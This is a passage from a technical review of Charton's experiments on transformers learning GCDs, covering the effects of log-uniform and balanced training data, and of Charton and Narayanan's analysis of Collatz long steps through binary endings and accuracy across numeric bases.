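With uniform sampling, 90% of operands are above 100,000, so a model almost never receives a pair of small numbers like (6, 9). Charton next drew the operands from a log-uniform distribution, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Each operand is $e^x$ rounded to the nearest integer, where x is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\log 10^6$. Both operands are then below 10 in about 3% of training pairs and below 100 in 11%. The test sets did not change.

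In base 10, the effect is to raise the number of correct GCDs from 13 to 48. The model learns 1, 2, 4 and 5 within three epochs and adds 3 and 8 by epoch 25. It takes until epoch 220 to learn 7 and 9, and until epoch 750 to learn 11. The best model, in base 2401, gets 73 GCDs right. Accuracy on random pairs is at least 94% in every base.

Charton's explanation is that the model memorises easy cases, which helps it with harder ones, much as children learn multiplication tables. More examples of large GCDs cannot be the reason. Charton describes the distribution of GCDs as unchanged, but large ones become somewhat rarer because small integers have no large divisors.

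Charton also changed the distribution of outcomes. With log-uniform outcomes, the program first draws a GCD k between 1 and 100 with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{C}{k}, \qquad \frac{1}{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{1}{i},$$

and then builds a pair with that GCD. GCD 1 falls from 61% of the training pairs to 19%, while GCD 97 becomes about 30 times as common. The table compares the two changes, separately and together:

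| Base | Uniform operands | Log-uniform outcomes only | Log-uniform operands only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 65 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 64 |
| 420 | 38 | 47 | 59 | 88 |
| 1000 | 22 | 31 | 71 | 91 |
| 2401 | 14 | 16 | 73 | 89 |
| 10000 | 22 | 62 | 56 | 88 |

(The figures are the correct GCDs of the best model in each group, and training lengths differ between columns.)

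With both changes, the best models get 91 GCDs right and miss only the nine primes from 59 to 97. Making P(k) proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ raises the count to 92 in six bases. Accuracy on random pairs drops slightly in base 1000, from 99.1% to 97.9%, but falls to 16.5% in base 2 because the model has too few examples of GCD 1 to learn it.

Africa and colleagues found a comparable benefit in modular exponentiation. Sampling a and b log-uniformly raised test accuracy from 13% to 80%, while making the outcomes uniform instead raised it only to 28%.

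### The GCDs that the best models miss

The wrong answers remain predictable with log-uniform operands. Charton lists 27 missed GCDs for bases 1024, 2401 and 2744:

| True GCD | How many | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Primes from 29 to 97 | 16 | 1 |
| 58, 62, 74, 82, 86, 94 | 6 | 2 |
| 87, 93 | 2 | 3 |
| 49 | 1 | 7 |
| 98 | 1 | 14 |
| 81 | 1 | 27 |

The model always outputs the largest divisor of the true GCD that it has learned. For example, if the true GCD is 58, which is 2 × 29, a model that has learned 2 but not 29 should answer 2.

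The list probably doesn't describe all three models exactly. Only the base-2401 model gets 73 GCDs right and misses 27; in Charton's results, the base-1024 model gets 71 right and the base-2744 model gets 72. It would also be strange for a base-2401 model to miss 49, because 2401 is a multiple of 49, so the last digit is enough to test divisibility by 49. Both base-2401 models in the earlier table learned 49 from uniform operands.

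G1 and G3 also fail for short periods. With log-uniform operands, a model takes several epochs to learn a new divisor, and during that time it sometimes predicts the old value and sometimes the new one, such as 7 and 49. Charton rarely observed this with uniform operands.

### Why a base-30 model learned 29 and 31

When trained on uniform operands and log-uniform outcomes, the base-30 model learned the GCDs 16, 29 and 31, but not 7, 11 or 13. Charton calls this counter-intuitive and does not explain it. Rarity is not the reason, since GCD 7 is about four times as common as GCD 29 in this training set.

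A plausible explanation, though an inference that nobody has tested on the model, is that 29 and 31 have unusually simple divisibility tests in base 30. Because B leaves remainder 1 on division by B − 1, so does every power of B, and therefore

$$\sum_i d_i B^i \equiv \sum_i d_i \pmod{B-1}.$$

A number written in base B is divisible by B − 1 exactly when the sum of its digits is, as in the test for 9 in base 10. The powers of B leave remainders 1 and −1 in turn when divided by B + 1, so the test for B + 1 alternately adds and subtracts digits. For example, 899 is 29 × 31, and its digits in base 30 are 29 and 29. Their sum is 58, a multiple of 29, and their difference is 0, a multiple of 31. A test for 7 in base 30 has to multiply successive digits by 1, 2, 4, 1 and 2 before adding them.

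Charton's other results only partially support this idea. With log-uniform outcomes, models in nine bases learned a total of 17 new divisors with prime factors that do not divide the base. Of these, 12 divide B − 1 or B + 1. In base 211, the model learned 2, 3, 5 and 7, which divide 210, and 4, which divides 212. But 2, 3 and 4 are weak evidence because each divides B − 1 or B + 1 in any base with which it shares no factor. Excluding them leaves 13 divisors, of which eight divide B − 1 or B + 1. The base-10000 model learned 7, 13 and 27, none of which divides 9,999 or 10,001. Models using large bases may need such shortcuts less, because almost every operand has only one or two digits.

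Base 31 is a bigger problem for the explanation. The digit sum in that base tests for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, all far more common divisors than 29, yet the model learned none of them in 700 epochs. A simple test may make a divisor easier to learn, but it evidently doesn't ensure that the model learns it.

### The sieve that Charton proposes

Charton concludes that the models learn a sieve algorithm. A model first learns to recognise multiples of the primes that divide the base, and of some powers of those primes, which sorts all input pairs into classes. In base 2, the classes correspond to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and each pair belongs to the class of the largest of these numbers that divides both operands. For every pair in a class, the model outputs the smallest GCD found in that class.

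When the model learns a new prime, each class of input pairs splits into those divisible by the prime and those not. Learning 3 in base 2 therefore creates six new classes, for 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. The model predicts a GCD correctly once it has learned every prime power that divides it.

The cross-entropy loss explains why the model outputs the smallest member of a class. Suppose a base-10 model can't distinguish among pairs whose GCD has no factor of 2 or 5. These GCDs include 1, 3, 7, 9 and 11, but 84% of the pairs have GCD 1. The model minimises its loss by giving each GCD a probability equal to its share of the pairs, so 1 is the most probable answer and the model outputs it every time. This depends on small GCDs being the most common, and G3 no longer holds when Charton makes all GCDs equally common in training.

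Euclid's algorithm, by contrast, replaces the larger number with the remainder on division by the smaller and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 160 and 120, the first remainder is 40, and 40 divides 120 exactly, so the GCD is 40. The method needs no list of divisors and works as well for a GCD of 97 as for a GCD of 2. If a model had learned it, one would not expect the base-10 model to get GCDs of 16 right and GCDs of 15 wrong, or the set of correct answers to depend on the prime factors of the base. Charton notes that the sieve is less efficient than Euclid's algorithm.

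The sieve fits both the jumps in learning and the wrong answers well, but its name is somewhat misleading. The sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes, removes 9 when it crosses out the multiples of 3. The models instead learn 4, 8 and 9 as separate steps, sometimes hundreds of epochs after 2 and 3. It is therefore more accurate to say that they add prime powers than to say, as Charton does, that new divisors are always prime because the model has already dealt with multiples of the old ones.

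We can show how the list of divisors grows more easily than how a trained model uses it. A network could produce the same outputs without sorting pairs into classes, by measuring the power of each prime separately and multiplying the results, as in the formula for f(k). Charton expects a model to learn all GCDs eventually, but the experiments don't show this, and models using some bases made no progress for hundreds of epochs.

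Recurrent networks seem to add divisors in a similar way. With uniform operands in base 1000, one LSTM configuration reached 22 correct GCDs in 500 epochs, the number that a transformer reaches after learning 3, while the other LSTM and both GRUs stayed at 14. Log-uniform operands raised the range in base 1000 to between 46 and 53. With log-uniform outcomes as well, the best recurrent result in any base was 76, against 91 for transformers. (The published results for that last experiment are identical for the smaller LSTM and the larger GRU in all ten bases, so one set is probably a copying error.)

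### Repeating examples

Sampling operands log-uniformly also causes repetition. Of 300 million pairs, 3% have both numbers below 10, so each of those pairs appears about 100,000 times on average. Charton and Kempe's work on repeated examples suggests that repetition itself can affect training.

The base-1000 models, trained on uniform operands, did best with 25 million distinct examples, averaging 62 correct GCDs. A model that had learned every power of the primes up to 13 would get the same number right. After a billion training examples, the average was 60 with 50 million distinct examples and 37 with 100 million. Models with fewer distinct examples overfitted and stopped improving, at about 38 correct GCDs with 5 million examples and 21 with 1 million.

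Charton and Kempe then mixed two sets of training examples to get repetition without overfitting. A quarter of the examples came from a random set of 50,000 pairs, each repeated about 3,000 times, and the rest came from a much larger set. After 600 million training examples, these models predicted an average of 69 GCDs correctly with 100 million distinct examples in total, and 67 with unlimited distinct examples. Without the repeated set, the average was 25 with unlimited data. For 100 million distinct examples without the repeated set, the paper's text gives 27 but a figure caption gives 37. The caption may have used the wrong training length, since 37 matches the result reported after a billion examples.

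The choice of repeated examples made little difference. A set with log-uniform operands and outcomes scored at most 72.6, against 69.4 for the best random set. Sets containing only small operands did no better than random ones, which is evidence against the idea that easy examples are what matters. Repeating only examples whose GCDs were products of 2 and 5 lowered performance. However, repeated and fresh examples had to be mixed within each batch. When each batch came from only one of the two sets, no model got more than 15 GCDs right.

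Charton and Kempe asked how a transformer could recognise an example that it last received some 200,000 examples earlier. Later work suggests that a model may not need to recognise repeated examples to benefit from them. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that smaller, repeated datasets also speed up learning in four other tasks, including modular addition. They trace the gain to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make some layers' weights grow faster and so help the other layers learn. Training first on random labels gave a similar speed-up, even though such labels contain no information about the task. Better starting weights or separate learning rates for different layers reduced, and sometimes removed, the advantage of small datasets.

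Zucchet and colleagues also found that repetition shortens the plateau in their toy task but slows learning in the long run. Neither group tested GCDs, and Liu and colleagues' account doesn't obviously explain the batch result. Their models benefited from training on a small set first and then on the full data, whereas Charton and Kempe's GCD models needed both kinds of example in every batch.

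## When balanced training data breaks the GCD rules

Log-uniform outcomes make small GCDs less dominant in training, and combined with log-uniform operands they raise the best count to 91 correct GCDs. Charton next removed the imbalance, so that each GCD from 1 to 100 made up 1% of the training pairs. The program generated these pairs the same way it generates the stratified test set. This cut GCD 1 from 61% of the pairs to 1% and made GCD 97 more than 150 times as common.

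Balancing the training data is a standard remedy when a model does poorly on rare answers. With balanced data in base 10, accuracy on random pairs swung wildly from one epoch to the next and the loss did not fall. Oddly, the number of GCDs the model predicted correctly still rose in steps.

### Base 10: new answers for the same classes

The table follows one base-10 model through three successive epochs:

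| | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random pairs | 81% | 6% | 4% |
| Correct GCDs | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Answer for GCDs 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 1 | 11 or 19 | 73 |
| Answer for GCDs 2, 6, 14, 18 | 2 | 66 | 26 |
| Answer for GCDs 4, 12 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer for GCDs 5, 15 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Answer for GCD 8 | 8 | 8 | 88 |

At epoch 267, the model answered 11 for about half the pairs in the third row and 19 for the rest. Every other answer in the table covers at least 91% of the pairs with that GCD.

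The answers look chaotic, but the groups are the ones that R3 produces. A base-10 model trained on natural data would answer 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 for these five rows. Charton sums up the behaviour in three new rules:

- U1: at a given epoch, the model usually gives one answer to all pairs with the same GCD, and in rare cases two or three.
- U2: GCDs in the same class get the same answer. Two GCDs belong to the same class if they have the same largest divisor among the learned products of the base's primes.
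- U3: the answer is a member of the class, and it varies from epoch to epoch.

U3 implies that the number of correct GCDs equals the number of classes, because the model correctly predicts exactly one GCD in each class.

There are 15 products of 2s and 5s up to 100, so a base-10 model can form at most 15 classes. The published lists of correct GCDs show that at epoch 268 the model got exactly one GCD right in each class. It was 73 in the class of 1, 26 in the class of 2, 55 in the class of 5, 88 in the class of 8, 30 in the class of 10, 48 in the class of 16, and the smallest member in the other nine classes. Five GCDs (40, 50, 64, 80 and 100) are alone in their class, so the model has no other member to predict. They were the only GCDs that were correct at all three epochs. This model had also learned 32 and 64, which the base-10 model trained on natural data had not.

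There are exceptions. At epoch 267, the model predicted both 55 and 95 correctly, although they belong to the same class. At epoch 581, its most common answer for GCD 12 was 18, given only 22% of the time, while it still answered 4 every time for GCD 4. Since 12 and 18 are both multiples of 3, the model may have been starting to split a class. Charton also reports a count of 17 in the base-10 runs, which is more than U2 allows.

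About 61% of random pairs have GCD 1, so accuracy jumps by about 61 points whenever the model happens to answer 1 for the class containing 1. Adding up $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ over the GCDs $k$ that the model predicts correctly gives about 80%, 6% and 4% for the three epochs, close to the measured values. Judged only by its score at epoch 266, the model would look like an ordinary base-10 model.

### Why the answers drift

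A model that can't tell the pairs in a class apart minimises its loss by giving each GCD a probability equal to its share of those pairs. The class of 1 contains 40 GCDs up to 100, so with balanced data each gets a probability of about 1/40, and the model predicts whichever is slightly higher for the whole class. Every weight update shifts the probabilities a little, so the prediction soon changes to another GCD. With natural data, GCD 1 is so much more probable than the others that these shifts don't change the prediction.

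Charton describes the model's choice as "somewhat random", but the published answers are more regular than that. In all seven epochs reported, the model answered either 5 or 55 for the class of 5, although the class has eight members (5, 15, 35, 45, 55, 65, 85 and 95). It always answered 4 or 44 for GCD 4, and 8 or 88 for GCD 8.

This probably happens because the decoder produces its answer one digit at a time, an explanation Charton does not discuss. Two of the eight members of the class of 5 begin with 5, and the other six each begin with a different digit. If all eight are equally probable, 5 is the most probable first digit. The model then either stops, which gives 5, or adds another 5, which gives 55. By the same reasoning, answers for the class of 2 should begin with 2 or 6, and answers for the class of 1 with 1, 3, 7 or 9. Every published answer for these five classes fits this explanation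 except the 18 for GCD 12.

### Forming classes and choosing answers

With natural training data, a model's outputs don't show whether it sorts pairs into classes or has learned a separate answer for each GCD. The outputs would be the same if it had learned "1 for GCD 3", "1 for GCD 7" and "5 for GCD 15" as unrelated facts.

Training on balanced data distinguishes the two possibilities. Between epochs 266 and 268, the model's answer for all eight GCDs in the table's third row changed from 1 to 73. An epoch is only about 1,200 weight updates, and eight unrelated facts are unlikely to all change to the same wrong answer that quickly. The change is much easier to explain if the model treats pairs with these GCDs as one class with one answer.

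The divisors that the model has learned to detect determine the classes, and the model predicts the most common GCD in each class. Charton and Narayanan later described GCD learning in the same way. When the data are balanced, no GCD is the most common, so the prediction for each class becomes unstable, but the model still forms the classes much as before.

Outputs alone can't show whether the network has one component that sorts pairs into classes and another that produces the answers. A network without these separate components would behave the same way if it computed the same probabilities for all the pairs it couldn't distinguish. A class would then be just a set of such pairs.

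### Base 1000: one GCD, many answers

In base 1000, balanced training began in the same way. The model formed 14 classes from products of 2s and 5s, and later split them as it learned new primes:

| By epoch | Newly learned prime | New classes | Total classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | none | none | 14 |
| 220 | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| 260 | 3 | 12 | 31 |
| 400 | 7 | 10 | 41 |

Simple multiplication reproduces these numbers. For example, learning 11 adds 11, 22, 44, 55 and 88, because 11 times any other learned divisor exceeds 100. Learning 11 before 3 is unusual, since 3 divides 33 of the 100 equally common GCDs and 11 divides only nine. Charton notes that balanced models no longer learn small primes in increasing order and that the order depends on the starting weights.

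By epoch 400, U1 had failed. For pairs with GCD 1, the model gave 18 different answers, none for more than 13% of the pairs. The most frequent were 41 and 83. The correct answer, 1, was not among the 18, so the model gave it for at most about 1% of these pairs. For pairs with GCD 5, the answers were 95 (36%), 85 (31%), 55 (21%) and 5 (12%).

The lists of predictions at this stage still have a pattern, so Charton's conclusion that the predictions are "neither deterministic nor interpretable" is slightly too strong. All 18 answers for GCD 1 are primes above 7, so none is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7, the primes other than 11 that the model could detect by then. All four answers for GCD 5 are either 5 or 5 times a prime above 7. The class still limits the possible answers, but it no longer determines which one a pair gets.

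The lists include 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55, although the model had supposedly separated the multiples of 11 by epoch 220. They contain no multiples of 13. One would expect this from a model that had learned 13 and not 11, so the lists may come from a different run.

The model may have gone from one answer per GCD to 18 because it was learning more. As long as it treats all pairs in a class alike, they all get the same answer, even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the others. Once the model picks up weak evidence about larger divisors such as 41 or 83, the probabilities differ slightly from pair to pair, which is enough to change the answer when the candidates are almost tied. The same evidence would have no visible effect in a model trained on natural data, where 1 is much more probable than the other candidates.

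This explanation is an inference, but it fits what happened next. The model began to learn individual GCDs, starting with the largest, which belong to the smallest classes. By epoch 740 it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right. In larger bases, models trained on balanced outcomes reached as many as 99. (For base 1000, one table in the published version gives 71 correct GCDs instead of 95.)

### The cost of 95 correct GCDs

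The base-1000 model did worst on the smallest GCDs. At epoch 740 it was right for 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. Even if it got every other GCD right, its accuracy on random pairs would be only

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(0.43 + \frac{0.74}{4} + \frac{0.85}{9} + \sum_{k \ge 4} \frac{1}{k^2}\right) \approx 60\%.$$

A program that always output 1 would do about as well, with 60.8%. The table compares this limit with the scores of models from earlier experiments:

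| Base | Training data | Correct GCDs | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 997 | natural | 1 | 61.3% |
| 2 | natural | 7 | 81.6% |
| 1000 | natural | 14 | 84.7% |
| 1000 | log-uniform operands and outcomes | 91 | 97.9% |
| 1000 | balanced outcomes | 95 | at most about 60% |

The base-2 model correctly predicts only seven GCDs, but they include 1, 2 and 4, which together account for 80% of random pairs. In base 1000, switching from log-uniform to balanced outcomes adds four correct GCDs but lowers accuracy by at least 37 percentage points.

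Charton and Kempe score their GCD models by the number of correct GCDs because accuracy on random pairs gives "overly optimistic" results. But the balanced model shows that this count can be just as misleading in the other direction, because the count gives GCD 97 the same weight as GCD 1, which is 9,409 times as common among random pairs.

Scores depend on the test distribution in other tasks too. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a transformer learned to sort four integers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999, and it sorted numbers from this distribution perfectly. But when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, its accuracy at comparing lengths stayed below 10% throughout training. Uniform sampling produces such a set about once in 57,000 examples, so the failure had almost no effect on the score for uniformly drawn numbers. The paper's remedy was a training set that balanced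 number lengths and included more numbers close to each other.

That remedy changes how often different kinds of input occur, much as log-uniform operands do for the GCD. Balancing the outcomes is riskier because it removes the default answer that a model relies on when it can't tell pairs apart. Charton and Kempe tested a milder version, in which they balanced the GCDs only in a small set of training examples that they repeated many times. The remaining examples followed the natural distribution, so GCD 1 was still the most common. Models trained this way predicted 42 to 56 GCDs correctly, depending on the settings, compared with 59 to 69 when the repeated set was random. Charton and Narayanan found that more balanced training data can also harm Collatz models.

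### Rules that depend on the data

The balanced experiments show that R3, the rule that the model outputs the largest divisor it has learned, depends on how common each GCD is in training as well as on arithmetic. The base-10 model answered 73 for pairs with GCD 1, although 73 does not divide 1. It still grouped pairs into the same classes as a model that follows R3, but its answers broke the rule.

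The new rules also predict less. With natural data in base 10, 13 correct GCDs were enough to predict all the other outputs. For the balanced model, one has to observe an answer from each of the 15 classes to predict the answers for the other 85 GCDs, and then repeat the observations after the next epoch. In base 1000 after epoch 400, this method fails because pairs with the same GCD get different answers. A rule for this model would have to use the operands themselves, and nobody has found one.

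The balanced models that get the most GCDs right are therefore the ones whose mistakes are least well explained. The base-1000 model does worst on GCDs 1, 2 and 3, which account for 83% of random pairs. It gets about 40% of random pairs wrong, and no published rule predicts what it will answer for them.

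## How binary endings fix the Collatz loops, and the order in which models learn them

Like the GCD models, the Collatz models learn their inputs class by class. Each Collatz class consists of integers with the same last binary digits. A GCD model can give one answer for a whole class because many pairs have the same GCD, but the long Collatz step κ(n) takes millions of different values, so a single answer is impossible. Instead, one simple formula gives κ(n) for every integer in a class.

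### The two loops

Computing κ(n) takes two loops, of lengths k and k'. The first applies k up-steps, each of which replaces an odd n with (3n + 1)/2. The second halves the result k' times.

Since n is odd, n + 1 is even. Let $2^k$ be the largest power of 2 that divides n + 1, so that $n = 2^k m - 1$ with m odd. One up-step gives

$$\frac{3(2^k m - 1) + 1}{2} = 2^{k-1} \cdot 3m - 1.$$

Each up-step therefore trades one factor of 2 for a factor of 3. After k of them the factors of 2 have run out, and the result is $3^k m - 1$, which is even because $3^k m$ is odd. Charton and Narayanan call this number the apex. If $2^{k'}$ is the largest power of 2 that divides the apex, then

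$$\kappa(n) = \frac{3^k m - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For n = 27, n + 1 is 28 = 4 × 7, so k = 2 and m = 7. The two up-steps lead from 27 to 41 and then to the apex, 62. One halving gives 31, so k' = 1 and κ(27) = 31. For n = 3, n + 1 is 4, so k is again 2, and the up-steps lead from 3 to 5 to 8. But 8 can be halved three times, so k' = 3 and κ(3) = 1.

For fixed k and k', κ(n) is a linear function of n. For k = 2 and k' = 1, it is (9n + 5)/8, which sends 11, 27 and 43 to 13, 31 and 49. Other loop lengths give other formulas, such as (3n + 1)/4 for k = k' = 1. A model that can multiply and divide by constants still has to work out which of these formulas applies to a given input.

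### Reading the loop lengths from the input

The first loop length, k, is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary, because adding 1 to n turns those 1s into 0s. For example, 27 is 11011 in binary, so k = 2.

Similarly, k' is the number of 0s at the end of the apex. The apex is not part of the input, so it is less obvious that the last binary digits of n also determine k'. The case k = 1 shows why they do.

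If k = 1, n ends in 01, so n = 4a + 1 for some integer a. The apex is 6a + 2, and the first halving gives 3a + 1. If a is even, n ends in 001 and 3a + 1 is odd, so the halvings stop and k' = 1.

If a is odd, let a = 2b + 1. Then n ends in 101, and a second halving gives 3b + 2. If b is odd, 3b + 2 is odd, so k' = 2 and n ends in 1101. If b is even, let b = 2c. Then n ends in 0101, and a third halving gives 3c + 1. This has the same form as 3a + 1, so the two cases repeat with c in place of a. If c is even, k' = 3 and n ends in 00101.

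| k' | Ending of n when k = 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 9 → 14 → 7 |
| 2 | 1101 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 |
| 3 | 00101 | 37 → 56 → 28 → 14 → 7 |
| 4 | 110101 | 53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5 |

Each ending, read from the right, matches the alternating string …010101 until one digit differs. The more digits match, the more halvings there are. If exactly q digits match, k' = q − 1.

### The general rule

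Charton and Narayanan proved a similar rule for every k, with a different string in place of …010101. The string $S_k$ ends in k 1s, and to their left a block $H_k$ repeats without end. The first three blocks are

$$H_1 = 10, \qquad H_2 = 111000, \qquad H_3 = 111101101000010010.$$

If the last t binary digits of n agree with $S_k$ and the next digit to the left differs, then k' = t − k. For this comparison, n has as many 0s in front as necessary.

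The number 3 has k = 2, so we compare it with $S_2$, which ends in …11100011. Written with leading 0s, 3 is …00000011. It agrees with $S_2$ on the last five digits and differs on the sixth, so k' = 5 − 2 = 3, as found above. The number 27, or …00011011, also has k = 2 but agrees with $S_2$ on only the last three digits, so k' = 3 − 2 = 1.

A long run of halvings requires a long match in the integer's binary ending. Charton and Narayanan give the example 001101000010010111, for which k = 3 and k' = 14. The smallest integer with this ending is 53,399. Its apex is 180,224, which is $2^{14}$ × 11, so one long Collatz step takes 53,399 to 11.

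Each pair (k, k') therefore has its own ending of k + k' + 1 digits, in which the last k + k' digits agree with $S_k$ and the one before them differs. (The paper describes the ending as the last k + k' + 1 digits of $S_k$, but the leftmost of these has to be flipped. For k = k' = 1, the last three digits of $S_1$ are 101, while the correct ending is 001.)

### Why the rule works

The proof writes the apex as the sum of $3^k P$, which depends on all of n, and $Q = 3^k - 1$, which depends only on k. Here P is the number left after removing the k final 1s from the binary form of n.

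Because $3^k$ is odd, the sum $3^k P + Q$ is even exactly when P and Q are both even or both odd. If both are even, halving the sum halves each of them. If both are odd, the halved sum is

$$3^k \cdot \frac{P-1}{2} + \frac{Q + 3^k}{2}.$$

In both cases P loses its last binary digit, while Q moves to the next number in a sequence that is the same for every n with this k. For example, 35 is 100011 in binary, so k = 2 and P is 1000:

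| Value | P in binary | Q | Parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (apex) | 1000 | 8 | both even |
| 40 | 100 | 4 | both even |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | both even |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | both odd |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | different, so the halvings stop |

There are four halvings, so k' = 4 and κ(35) = 5. The halvings continue as long as the next digit of n matches the parity of Q, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. When k = 2, Q runs through 8, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 7, then returns to 8. Writing the parity digits from right to left gives 111000, which is $H_2$.

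For any k, Q takes each value below $3^k$ that is not a multiple of 3 once before it returns to its starting value. This follows from a standard fact about powers of 2 modulo powers of 3. There are $2 \cdot 3^{k-1}$ such values, so the blocks have 2, 6, 18 and 54 digits for k from 1 to 4.

### How common each pair of loop lengths is

The rule also gives the frequency of each pair. An input has loop lengths k and k' if its last k + k' + 1 binary digits form the right ending. The final digit of an odd number is always 1, and each of the other k + k' digits is right with probability 1/2. Hence

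$$P(k, k') = \frac{1}{2^{k+k'}} = \frac{1}{2^k} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{k'}}.$$

The product form means the two loop lengths are independent. A quarter of odd integers have k = k' = 1. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) each account for an eighth, and only one odd integer in 32 has k above 5. Both loop lengths average 2, so a typical long step multiplies n by about $(3/2)^2/2^2$, or 9/16.

### Earlier versions of the theorem

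Much of this follows from Terras (1976), *A stopping time problem on the positive integers*, which studied the pattern of odd and even numbers at the start of a Collatz sequence. Each of the $2^N$ possible patterns of length N corresponds to exactly one residue class modulo $2^N$. A long Collatz step is one such pattern, with k odd numbers, k' even numbers and then another odd number. For example, the sequence from 3 runs 3, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1, and the integers with the same pattern are those that leave remainder 3 on division by 64. Terras's result therefore implies both that each pair (k, k') has a single ending of k + k' + 1 binary digits and the frequencies of the pairs.

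The frequencies also follow from a theorem that Charton, in *Mathematical Discovery*, a set of lecture slides, names as related. Kontorovich and Sinai, in *Structure Theorem for (d, g, h)-Maps*, treat the map that multiplies an odd number by 3, adds 1 and divides by 2 as often as possible. They record the number of divisions at each step. For example, 17 goes to 13 after two divisions and 13 goes to 5 after three, so the record is (2, 3). The next integer with the same record and the same remainder modulo 6 is 209, which is 17 + 6 × $2^{2+3}$. In this notation, a long Collatz step is a record of k − 1 ones followed by k' + 1. These numbers add up to k + k', and Kontorovich and Sinai's formula gives the frequency $2^{-(k+k')}$. (Charton dates the theorem to 2006, but an annotated bibliography, *The 3x+1 Problem*, lists it under 2002.)

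The repeating blocks appear in earlier work on the Collatz conjecture. *Some contributions to Collatz conjecture* (Colussi, 2017) recalls Colussi's earlier description of the binary strings of the odd integers that reach 1 in a given number of odd-to-odd steps. Patrick Chisan Hew later showed that the building blocks of these strings are the repeating binary digits of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. For example, 1/9 is 0.000111000111… in binary, and $H_2$ is the same repeating block with a different starting point.

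*Binary expression of ancestors in the Collatz graph* (Stérin, 2019) extended Colussi's description from 1 to any target number. The integers 5, 21 and 85 show how the blocks arise. All three reach 1 after one up-step and a run of halvings. In binary they are 101, 10101 and 1010101, each with one more "10" in front than the last.

Stérin also shows how to build an ending one digit at a time. Each step starts with the smallest number that follows the required pattern so far. If the next value in its sequence has the required parity, a 0 is added to the front of the ending, and otherwise a 1. For the pair (2, 1), the pattern is odd, odd, even, odd. The smallest number that begins odd, odd, even is 3, or 011 in three digits. Its sequence begins 3, 5, 8, 4, and 4 is even instead of odd, so the ending becomes 1011. The smallest number with this ending is 11, whose sequence begins 11, 17, 26, 13,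 as required. Each further step of a Collatz sequence depends on one more binary digit of the starting number.

Charton and Narayanan cite Colussi and Stérin, but not Terras or Kontorovich and Sinai. Charton and Narayanan's own theorem is correct and gives a direct way to read k' from the input. They looked for it because their models' correct predictions were grouped by binary ending, which is unusual evidence in number theory.

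### Accuracy in 56 bases

The number of times that 2 divides the base accounts for much of the spread in the Collatz models' accuracy, from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32:

| Largest power of 2 that divides the base | Bases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 | at least 99% in all seven |
| 4 | 4, 12, 20, 28, 36, 44, 52 | at least 95%, with 12 and 36 above 99.5% |
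| 2 | 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 54 | from about 82% (base 38) to just over 99% (base 18) |
| 1 | the 28 odd bases | from 25% to 89% |

The paper's text puts every even base at 88% or more, but its results for base 38 are lower. Among the odd bases, only base 33 exceeds 83%.

The theorem may explain this ranking. Since 24 is a multiple of 8, the last base-24 digit of n determines its last three binary digits, the last two determine six, and so on. For example, 27 has the digits 1 and 3 in base 24. The last digit, 3, is 011 in binary, and 27 in binary is 11011, which ends in 011. In base 38, each additional digit is only guaranteed to determine one more binary digit. In an odd base, even the last binary digit depends on every digit of the number. How models using odd bases find the binary digits is an open question.

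Being a multiple of 3 seems to help too. Bases 12 and 36 lead the second row of the table, and bases 18 and 6 lead the third. The arithmetic is probably easier in such bases. Gomezjurado Gonzalez points out that in an even base B, each digit of n/2 depends on just two digits of n. If $d_i$ is a digit of n and $d_{i+1}$ is the digit to its left, the matching digit of n/2 is

$$e_i = \left\lfloor \frac{d_i}{2} \right\rfloor + (d_{i+1} \bmod 2) \cdot \frac{B}{2}.$$

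Halving 36 in base 10 gives a last digit of 3 + 5 = 8, where the 3 is half of 6 and the 5 comes from the odd digit to the left. Tripling is just as local if the base B is a multiple of 3, with each digit of the result depending only on the matching digit and the one to its right. Three times a digit then leaves a remainder of at most B − 3 when divided by B, so a carry of 1 or 2 from the right can't cause a further carry. In other bases, a single carry can travel through many digits, as it does when 3 × 3334 gives 10002 in base 10.

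This cannot be the whole explanation, because models in bases 8, 16 and 32, which are not multiples of 3, still exceed 99.5% accuracy, while the base-3 model is the worst. In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments on a single Collatz step, base 24 again ranked first, with 99.8% accuracy, followed by bases 6 and 18 among the 15 tested. But base 2 peaked briefly at 56% and ended at 0%, whereas Charton and Narayanan's base-2 model exceeded 95%. Training conditions evidently also affect accuracy in individual bases.

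### The same levels and the same classes

The odd-base accuracies range from 25% to 89%, but most fall in two narrow ranges. Eight of the 28 models score between 55% and 57%, and another eleven score between 70% and 72%. The same values appear in the learning curves, where accuracy stays at one level for many epochs and then jumps to the next. All bases pass through the same levels, unlike in the GCD task.

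Models at the same level tend to be right and wrong on the same inputs. Charton and Narayanan tested the base-15 and base-17 models, which both score about 82%, on the same 100,000 integers. Both models were right on 80,997 integers and both were wrong on 16,955, so they agreed on 98%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 70%. An integer's digits look quite different in bases 15 and 17, so the agreement must come from a property of the integers themselves.

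That property turned out to be the binary ending. In almost every residue class modulo a large enough power of two, accuracy was either above 95% or below 1%. For the base-11 model, the eight odd classes modulo 16 look like this:

| Remainder modulo 16 | Binary ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 99.9% |
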